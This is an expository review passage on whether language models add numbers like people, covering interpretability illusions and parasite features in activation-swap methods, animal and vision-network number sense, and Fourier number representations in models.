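The third hidden number equals the input, x, and carries it to the output. The first also equals x but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant.

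Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source. This happens because the first number differs between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second number, which changes the output. Normally no information reaches the output through this direction, even though the swap makes it look as though the direction holds the input.

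Transformers have many activation dimensions that make this possible. In GPT-2 Small (2019), each MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers but reduces them to 768 before passing them on, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on the rest of the network.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier work had traced how the model chooses the right name and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed very little. Using distributed alignment search, the researchers still found a direction in that layer that seemed to hold the order of the names. Swapping activations along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the swap reduced the preference by only 13.5%, and swapping the whole layer slightly increased it.

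The same method can also find a direction that the model really uses. The researchers found one in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer adds to. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model tended to favour the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads could not read.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these directions as real facts about how networks represent information. They also point out that the swap in layer 8 changed the model's chosen name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They say their own work on Alpaca (2023) reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues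 had argued that a shift in preference too small to change the name still matters, because a few components with shifts of that size could together change it.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of removing the disconnected part can reject a correct direction. In the tiny network, the third hidden number does carry the input. But its direction has a disconnected part too, because lowering the second number by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that without that part, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction would fail the test.

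That figure depends on whether one stretches the direction back to full length after removing part of it, as Makelov and colleagues do before swapping. If one does that here, the correct direction gives 5 again, but so does the misleading one. The tiny network has only one combination of hidden numbers that affects the output, so the test can't distinguish the two directions with or without the stretching. The test can be more informative in a transformer, where hundreds of dimensions affect the output.

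Another experiment by Makelov and colleagues provides better evidence. They replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a successful swap can't show that a layer contains any.

Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. A direction that reliably controls a model may be useful even if the model doesn't normally use it. But whether a language model adds like a person depends on what it does without intervention, so showing that a direction controls the model isn't enough to answer that question.

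### Linking two unrelated directions

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. Both can be active in the model, as long as the model doesn't use one to control the other. They define two kinds of direction:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs into two groups, such as sums with and without a carry.
- A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when activations move along it, for example by making an answer ten higher or lower.

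A parasite feature is a false variable that an alignment map creates by linking two such directions. A linear map that can stretch activations as well as rotate them can read a difference along one direction, r, and write it along another, w:

- new activation = base + (r · source – r · base) × w

Suppose, as a made-up example, that sums with a carry are at +1 along r, sums without one are at –1, and adding w once raises the answer by 5. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the difference is –1 – 1 = –2, so the answer falls by 10, from 91 to 81. Swapping the base and source raises the answer to 18 + 11 from 29 to 39. If both sums have the same carry, the answer doesn't change. The school method predicts all of these results, even if the model never uses r when it adds.

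Sutter and colleagues prove that a map of this kind exists whenever some amount of stretching, k, meets two conditions:

- k × the largest difference within a group is too small to change the output.
- k × the smallest difference between the groups is large enough to change it.

The groups therefore have to be compact and far enough apart, but they don't have to be related to the output. A similar proof for pure rotations requires stricter conditions, because a rotation can't stretch the difference between the groups.

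The researchers first tested an invented grammar in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model should connect gender to verb number, but they trained a map on Pythia 1B (2023) that made the verb depend on the subject's gender. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it could stretch just two coordinates. A map of this kind also worked in Qwen2 1.5B (2024). In GPT-2 Medium (2019), a pure rotation did about as well, so restricting maps to rotations may not prevent a wrong hypothesis from passing the test.

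### The carry in Llama

The carry is more worrying, because researchers had a plausible reason to look for it. MIB treats it as a variable that language models may really have, though it warns that they may not. Rotations had failed to control the carry consistently in Llama 3.1 8B, so Sutter and colleagues used the slightly more flexible map. They trained it on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 new items. The map worked best in layer 20.

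They then examined the two coordinates that the map had found. They moved randomly chosen sums to points throughout this two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. The result can be simplified as follows, where a swap replaces only the first coordinate:

| Position | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with a carry, such as 27 + 64 | 1 | –1 | None |
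| Sums without a carry, such as 18 + 11 | –1 | 1 | None |
| 27 + 64 after the swap | –1 | –1 | –10 |
| 18 + 11 after the swap | 1 | 1 | +10 |

Ordinary sums with and without a carry all lie in a region where the answer stays the same. This is hard to reconcile with the coordinates holding a carry, because moving 27 + 64 all the way to where sums without a carry lie should then give 81. According to the map of the space, it would still give 91. The answer changes only when the swap combines one coordinate from each sum, which puts the activation outside both groups. By contrast, when the researchers trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

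They also removed both coordinates from the model. Its accuracy on two-digit additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions instead left it at 99.12% on average. This suggests that Llama hardly needs these coordinates to add. The check isn't conclusive by itself because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

In the most revealing check, they trained the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. Every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. A map could make Llama behave as if adding 7 and 4 produced a "carry" of 7, so that 27 + 64 became 84. No sensible method of addition has such a step. If a carry of 7 passes the test as easily as a carry of 10, passing is very weak evidence for the school method.

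Someone who agrees with Wu and colleagues could rightly answer that the map has still found something real, since the model responds to the swap. But that response shows what the model can be made to do. Sutter and colleagues argue that a test that accepts almost any pair of well-separated directions can't identify the steps the model takes by itself. They don't claim to have shown that Llama has no carry. It could have one in a nonlinear form, or somewhere they did not look.

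### Which checks would expose a false carry

Testing on new inputs is the most familiar safeguard, and it exposed the nonlinear maps that failed on new names. But it would not have exposed the false carry, which worked on new sums. It also did not expose another parasite feature in Llama, which made the model's judgement of a review depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. This map still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other, on average, on test reviews that used different nouns and adjectives from the training reviews.

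Requiring simpler maps helps, but it can't settle whether a hypothesis is right. Dalton's linear map mostly failed to control a carry in Olmo, so linear maps don't succeed everywhere. Sutter and colleagues (2025) suggest using only linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear variable, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. That would count against a complicated map for a carry, but would do little to rule out the map in *Parasite Features*, which needed only two stretched coordinates.

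Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it. This makes it harder for a swap to create a route around the model's normal computation. But the false carry was in the residual stream too, so this advice would not have prevented it. They also recommend finding out what a direction does beyond changing the final answer, which is more useful here. For a carry, researchers could check which components write it after reading the units digits, and which read it when producing the tens digit. A false carry should fail the second check, because the model doesn't normally use it to choose the tens digit.

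Testing a deliberately false hypothesis is probably the best first check for a borrowed human strategy. Without knowing how the model really adds, researchers can train one map for a carry of 10 and another for a carry of 7, with the same data and the same flexibility. If both maps succeed, the result for 10 is weak evidence for column addition. If only the map for 10 succeeds, the carry becomes more plausible, though training might still create a false carry more easily for 10 than for 7. The learned intervention in MIB that succeeded up to 65% of the time in Llama would be more convincing if it passed a comparison like this.

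A network with random weights is a similar control for nonlinear maps. It is less useful for ruling out a parasite feature. A trained network has a direction that shifts its answers by ten whether or not it carries digits when it adds, but a random network may have no such direction.

Some of the evidence for carries in small networks is less exposed to these problems. Quirke and colleagues patched carries without training a map to produce the predicted answer, so no map could have linked two unrelated directions. Their experiments don't rule out other algorithms that would respond in the same way.

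To address that problem, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, including an account of why the parts left out of an explanation don't matter, and several kinds of evidence for the same explanation. Their two algorithms for XOR also show why researchers should test rival hypotheses. For addition, they could look for the column sums and carry of the school method, then look equally hard for an estimate and an exact last digit. If both hypotheses pass, the tests give no reason to favor the school method. The same applies to hypotheses that did not come from people, since a learned map could also make a false set of dials appear to work.

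## What animals and other neural networks show about shared number processing

Monkeys and some neural networks trained on pictures judge numbers of dots much as people do. These resemblances could support human strategy models in a way that experiments on a single network can't. If very different systems have all developed the same method, a language model may have developed it too. The strength of this argument depends on why the systems resemble each other.

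### Common descent and shared constraints

Two species can share a trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor. They can also evolve it separately under similar pressures, which biologists call convergent evolution. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eyes, which evolved independently in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus.

If two species inherited a trait from a common ancestor, they probably share much of the mechanism behind it, so a study of neurons in monkeys is a reasonable guide to neurons in people. Convergence, in which similar traits arise independently, is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. It suggests that a problem favours a certain kind of solution, but the details can differ. For example, octopus and human eyes both focus light with a lens, but the nerve fibres run behind the retina in an octopus and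 in front of it in a person.

Language models and people have no common ancestor, so if a model adds like a person, the likely reasons are that both must follow the rules of arithmetic, both use base-ten numerals, or the model learned the method from human-written text. None of these guarantees that they use the same internal steps.

### A horse that could not add

At the start of the 20th century, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to solve all kinds of number problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. Beran (2008) recounts in *The Evolutionary and Developmental Foundations of Mathematics* that Hans was watching people who did the arithmetic themselves and moved slightly, without meaning to, when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he noticed the movement. For decades afterwards, many scientists doubted that animals could grasp number, but later researchers learned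 to rule out such cues.

A language model could likewise give a correct answer without adding if the sum and its answer appear together in its training text. Researchers can guard against this by testing sums that the text is unlikely to contain.

Experiments on animal addition also have to rule out other quantities that usually vary with number. *Basic Math in Monkeys and College Students* (Cantlon and Brannon, 2007) describes pigeons that learned how much food various symbols stood for and then reliably chose the pair of symbols with the larger total. When researchers varied the number of food items but kept the total amount of food the same, the pigeons failed. Their earlier choices had looked just like addition of numbers, but they had apparently added amounts of food.

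### Two monkeys and fourteen students

Cantlon and Brannon gave the same addition task to two adult rhesus macaques and 14 university students. A touchscreen showed a set of dots and then, half a second later, another set. Two more sets then appeared, and the monkey or student had to touch the one with as many dots as the first two sets together. The students were told not to count, and the monkeys got a little Kool-Aid for each correct choice.

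The monkeys practised on about 14,000 trials, first with 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and 4 + 4, and then with all pairs of numbers that add up to 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16. The monkeys might have memorised which sets belonged together, so Cantlon and Brannon introduced new sums of 3, 7, 11 and 17. They rewarded either choice on these trials so that the monkeys couldn't learn the answers during the test. Boxer chose correctly 70% of the time and Feinstein 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

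The researchers also checked whether the monkeys were using shortcuts. The monkeys still did better than chance when the wrong choice had as many dots as one of the two original sets, and when the total area of the dots favoured the wrong choice. They answered on a screen in soundproofed booths, so they were unlikely to get the kind of help that Hans received.

On the 40 problems that both species solved, the students were right 94% of the time and the monkeys 76%. Their average response times, 0.94 and 1.10 seconds, did not differ reliably. Both species showed the same pattern of errors, finding a choice harder when the ratio between the right and wrong numbers was closer to 1. For example, 12 against 16 was harder than 4 against 8, although the numbers in each pair differ by four.

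### Why dots are not digits

Psychologists explain this pattern with the approximate number system, which lets people and many animals judge quantities without counting. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) contrasts this system with the symbolic system, which people learn through their culture and use for exact calculation.

In the model that Cantlon and Brannon used, the brain represents a number n as a noisy quantity. Its average is n, and its standard deviation is w × n, where w, the Weber fraction, measures how imprecise the individual is. If one leaves out a further term for the noise from storing a sum, the chance of telling two numbers n₁ and n₂ apart is:

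- chance of a correct choice = Φ(|n₁ – n₂| / (w × √(n₁² + n₂²)))

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given value. Doubling both numbers doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction, so only their ratio matters. The best-fitting Weber fraction was 0.22 for the students and 0.45 for the monkeys, which gives:

| Choice | Ratio | Students | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 8 | 0.50 | 98% | 84% |
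| 12 or 16 | 0.75 | 82% | 67% |
| 85 or 95 | 0.89 | 64% | 57% |
| 95 or 96 | 0.99 | 51% | 51% |

The last two rows go far beyond the numbers in the experiment, but they show why this evidence concerns estimation and not exact sums. Someone who relied only on the approximate number system could hardly tell 95, the correct answer to 36 + 59, from 85, the result of forgetting the carry.

The system would also be too imprecise to replace the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). For a sum of 95, a Weber fraction of 0.22 means a typical error of about 21, but an estimate has to be within 5 of the sum for an exact last digit to determine it. People can estimate 36 + 59 far more precisely from written numbers, but they do so using the digits, which dots don't have.

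The experiment is another reason to distinguish the two kinds of addition. Monkeys and students were about as accurate when adding two sets of dots as when they saw all the dots at once and only had to match their number. Column addition, by contrast, has extra steps, and people are slower and make more mistakes when one of those steps is a carry.

Cantlon and Brannon conclude that people and monkeys inherited this ability from a common ancestor and probably add dots in much the same way, though they acknowledge that the exact mechanism is unknown. In one proposal they discuss, the brain represents each set as something like a bar in a chart and adds by putting the bars end to end. The fit of a single formula to both species doesn't confirm this, because the formula describes how errors grow, not the steps used to add.

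Recordings from monkeys' brains suggest that more than one mechanism could be involved. Beran describes neurons that respond most strongly to a particular number, and others, in a nearby region, that become steadily more or less active as the number of items grows. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, a review that compares species, calls the second kind of response a summation code and cites evidence that it is the more general mechanism. Either code could produce choices that depend on the ratio between numbers, so behaviour alone doesn't show which mechanism is responsible, even in a close relative of humans.

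### Number units in networks that never learned to count

Vision networks share no ancestors with monkeys, so they can show how much of this resemblance depends on descent. In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported that number-selective units had emerged in a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs. Zhang and Wu describe the method in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Nasr and colleagues showed the network 336 images of 1 to 30 dots or other shapes and recorded the 37,632 units in a late layer. They counted a unit as selective if its activity changed with the number of items but not with the style of the image, such as whether the dots varied in size or always had the same total area.

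By this standard, 3,601 units (9.6%) were selective. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, as number neurons in monkeys do. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, Nieder said the result could explain "why even newborns or untrained, wild animals have a number sense".

Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with more images than the original study, which had seven for each combination of number and style. With 20, only about 2% of the units counted as selective, and with 80, none did. In an untrained network with random weights, 12.8% of the units passed the original test. They concluded that the analysis was faulty and that the original network had no sense of number.

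The first part of this criticism is stronger than the second. A unit counted as selective if it showed a reliable effect of number and no reliable effect of style. With few images, this test can easily miss a moderate effect of style, so many units pass that shouldn't. But with enough images, it detects even a tiny effect of style and rejects units that respond mostly to number. Chance alone doesn't explain the selective units, because only about 1% of units with no real sensitivity to number would pass the test. So the network probably had many units whose activity depended on number, though few or none that ignored everything else.

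Other researchers have treated the selectivity of untrained networks as a finding in itself. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of AlexNet, a vision network from 2012, and still found units tuned to number. They suggest that an inborn number sense could arise in a similar way, without any learning. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a later paper from the original group, accepts that such units appear without training and takes this as a sign that a spontaneous number sense rests on inherent mechanisms.

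Training can still change how a network represents number. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* found that trained and untrained versions of AlexNet differ in how they represent the number of objects in realistic pictures, and attributes the difference to experience. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* followed a network as it learned to connect quantities with number symbols. Learning completely reorganised the units, and those that were number-selective beforehand were not critical to the network's later number representations. A researcher who found the early units would have been wrong to assume that later arithmetic was built on them.

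Zhang and Wu also trained a network to identify the number of items in an image. On images like those in its training, it was 95.6% accurate, and 68.4% of its late units were selective, with responses closely resembling those of monkey neurons. When object sizes varied 50% more than in training, its accuracy fell to 64.2%, although it still did well with up to four items. A network can therefore have monkey-like response curves even if its ability to identify number is much more fragile than a monkey's.

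Networks can match both the responses of neurons and the choices people make. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) had 40 people and 144 networks decide which of two images contained more dots. The networks first learned to reproduce images, without any information about number, and a simple classifier then learned to judge which image had more dots. Both people and networks relied mainly on number, but the size and spacing of the dots also influenced their choices. As the networks were trained on more images, their Weber fraction improved from 0.32 to 0.22, which Testolin and colleagues compare to the improvement during childhood.

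Neural networks reproduce the pattern without sharing any ancestry with animals, so the pattern alone can't show that monkeys and people inherited it. The case for inheritance is still good, but it depends on other facts, such as their close relationship and the similar brain regions they use for number. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* argues that a number sense can emerge from constraints on a system's architecture and learning. If that is right, finding one in a new system is evidence about those constraints, but only weak evidence about whether the system works like a human brain.

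### How language models judge two numbers

Language models learn mostly from numerals, which are strings of characters as well as numbers. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models from 2024 to rate how similar two numbers are, for every pair from 0 to 999. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers then compared the ratings with two measures of distance:

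- **Log-linear distance.** This comes from research on how people perceive number. Apart from a small correction for zero, it equals 1 – (smaller number / larger number), so it depends on ratio.
- **Edit distance.** This is the smallest number of characters one has to change, add or remove to turn one numeral into the other.

The two measures can disagree sharply:

| Pair | Log-linear distance | Edit distance |
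|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 0.005 | 3 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.50 | 1 |

On average, log-linear distance explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance 21%, and the two together 73%. The plain difference between the numbers explained less than log-linear distance. The models' ratings therefore resemble human number perception mixed with something like a comparison of spellings. Edit distance explained 31% when Marjieh and colleagues marked the numbers as text in the prompt, and still 16% when they marked them as integers.

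This mixture can cause mistakes. In one test, the model had to choose which of two chemical concentrations, 685 or 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong number, which had more digits matching the target, in 37% of such problems and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. GPT-4o made this mistake in 0.02% and 0.41%, respectively.

Marjieh and colleagues compared the models with a formula and did not ask people the same questions, so the study can't show whether matching digits influence people too. The study also concerns similarity, and a model could rate numbers as people do without using those ratings to add.

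Hu and colleagues looked for human-like patterns inside four models: BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019), Qwen2.5 7B (2024) and its mathematical version, Qwen2.5-Math (2024). When people decide which of two digits is larger, they are slower if the digits are close together, if both are large, or if their ratio is close to 1. A transformer has no comparable response time, so the researchers measured how similar the activations for two numbers were, assuming that similar activations correspond to slow human responses.

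They used the numbers from 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order, comparison and arithmetic. The effects of distance and ratio appeared clearly across these tasks. The effect of size was consistent in BERT but inconsistent in Qwen2.5-Math. For example, in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared in sentences about the next number but not in those about the previous number.

Any arrangement that puts the nine numbers in order, with the larger ones closer together, would produce all three effects. The activations are therefore better evidence of how the numbers are arranged than of what the model does with them. Hu and colleagues also found that the arrangement had nearly the same shape in different tasks but lay along largely different directions in the activations. Juan and colleagues warn that common measures of similarity can't distinguish identical directions from rotated ones.

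### Larger numbers and more errors

Language models also tend to make more errors with larger numbers, which looks like the problem-size effect in people. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) examined this in word problems. An earlier benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, used 100 school problems with the names and numbers changed. Models did worse on the new versions, and the benchmark's creators concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

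Długosz and colleagues tested 20 of these models again, including Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024). Only eight showed a statistically reliable change, and the rewritten problems contained larger numbers than the originals. The researchers measured number size by adding the base-ten logarithms of all the numbers in a problem. For a problem with 36 and 59, this gives 1.56 + 1.77 = 3.33, and each extra digit in a number adds about 1. Accounting for number size removed the effect of rewriting in half of the cases that had remained significant.

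They propose that large numbers are harder because tokenizers split them into more pieces and because they are rarer in training text. Large numbers also have more columns, so a model with a short lookahead has more chances to misjudge a carry.

Rarity could affect people too, but psychologists usually explain people's difficulty with larger sums by competition between stored facts or the time it takes to count, and neither can be inferred from a model's errors. Tokens also can't explain why people find 4 + 5 harder than 2 + 3. A more informative test would compare sums that are about equally common and that a model splits into the same number of tokens. If errors still rose with size, the two reasons that Długosz and colleagues give would not fully explain them.

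### The same spikes in very different systems

Fourier features are the best-documented case of different systems arriving at similar number representations. Fu and colleagues examined the list of numbers that each system assigns to a numeral before further processing. They measured how strongly these lists repeat at each period as the numerals run from 0 to 999, with strong repetition showing up as a spike.

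They found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers such as GPT-2 (2019), Llama 4 (2025) and DeepSeek-V3 (2024), and language models with other designs, such as Mamba (2023). The spikes also appeared in GloVe and FastText, older methods that represent a word by the words that appear near it. They even appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 more often than neighbours such as 47. Since a list of counts has no method of addition, a spike isn't evidence that a system has one.

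Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder after division by the period. For a period of 10, the remainder is the last digit. To make the comparison fair, they trained several networks of broadly similar size on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They scored the probes so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100. For a period T:

- score = 100 × (accuracy – 1/T) / (1 – 1/T)

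| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | Score for period 2 | Score for period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Raw token frequencies | Yes | Chance | Chance |

Gated DeltaNet and the LSTM, a much older design, are recurrent networks, which update a running summary as they process text. A score of 85 for period 10 means the probe found the right last digit about 87% of the time. The LSTM's spike at 10 was larger than the transformer's, yet the probe did no better than guessing on the LSTM. Two older word-based methods trained on the same text scored in between, at 27 and 29 for period 10.

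### How a spike can be useless to a probe

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary for a linear probe to read the remainder, but not sufficient. Their proof uses a made-up system that represents each number n by a single value:

- value = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

If A is 5 and B is 0.03, then 36 has the value 30.09 and 996 has the value 32.97. Numbers ending in 6 all have values between 30 and 33, and those ending in 7 have values between 35 and 38, so a probe can easily separate the two groups.

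If B is 50 instead, 36 has the value 180, 37 has 185 and 46 has 230. The numbers are now in their ordinary order, so their last digits run repeatedly from 0 to 9. A linear probe can only cut this line into ten stretches, one for each digit, so it can be right at most 10.9% of the time. The spike at 10 is the same size as before, because it depends on A and not on B.

Every number in this example still has its own value, so a more flexible probe could recover the last digit. The linear probe's failure shows only that the digit is hard to separate from the rest of the number. Similarly, in the LSTM, the differences between numbers with the same last digit obscured the differences between last digits.

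Fu and colleagues say that earlier work, including the studies by Nanda and Zhou, inferred too much from spikes. Their objection is fair when applied to the spikes alone, but both studies also removed Fourier features from the networks and found that performance dropped, which is evidence that the networks used them.

### Where readable last digits come from

The spikes need very little from the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, drawn so that each number remained as common as before, the transformer still developed them, but the probe fell to chance. Other changes reduced its score for the last digit by different amounts:

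| Training text | Score for period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85 |
| At most eight numbers interact | 77 |
| No two numbers interact | 45 |
| Number sequences moved to unrelated text | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random | Chance |

The transformer learns to separate last digits partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. The network's design and the training procedure also matter. The LSTM's score rose from chance to 39 when the researchers added connections that let information skip layers.

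They also trained transformers only on addition. When a number took up several tokens of three digits each, the transformers developed the usual spikes, and probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and answer fitted into one token, the representations varied with the training procedure and the random starting point, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance.

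Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each token requires. In 36,412 + 59,183, the last token of the answer is 412 + 183 = 595. If that sum were 1,000 or more, the model would have to keep only its last three digits and add 1 to the preceding token. Each token is a sum that wraps around at 1,000, which suits representations that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. This is the column rule taught in school with 1,000 in place of 10, though a model that solves the task needn't follow that rule internally.

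The periods depend on how people write numbers. When networks were trained on addition in base 15, probes could read the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. Networks trained in base 16 developed spikes at irregular places, and the probes failed. The resemblance between models therefore seems to come more from base-ten notation and tokenization than from how people calculate in their heads.

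In eight trained language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, the scores for periods of 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. For a period of 7, seven of the models scored near chance, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 84. Base ten gives no obvious reason to separate numbers by their remainder after division by 7, so similar scores for 2, 5 and 10 don't mean that the models represent numbers alike in every respect.

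Even a perfect probe score doesn't show how a model adds. A model whose last digits are easy to read from its representation could add them on a dial, look up the last digit of 6 + 9 in a stored table, or use them in column addition with a carry. All three methods use the last digits, so researchers can't identify the model's method by finding those digits in its representation.
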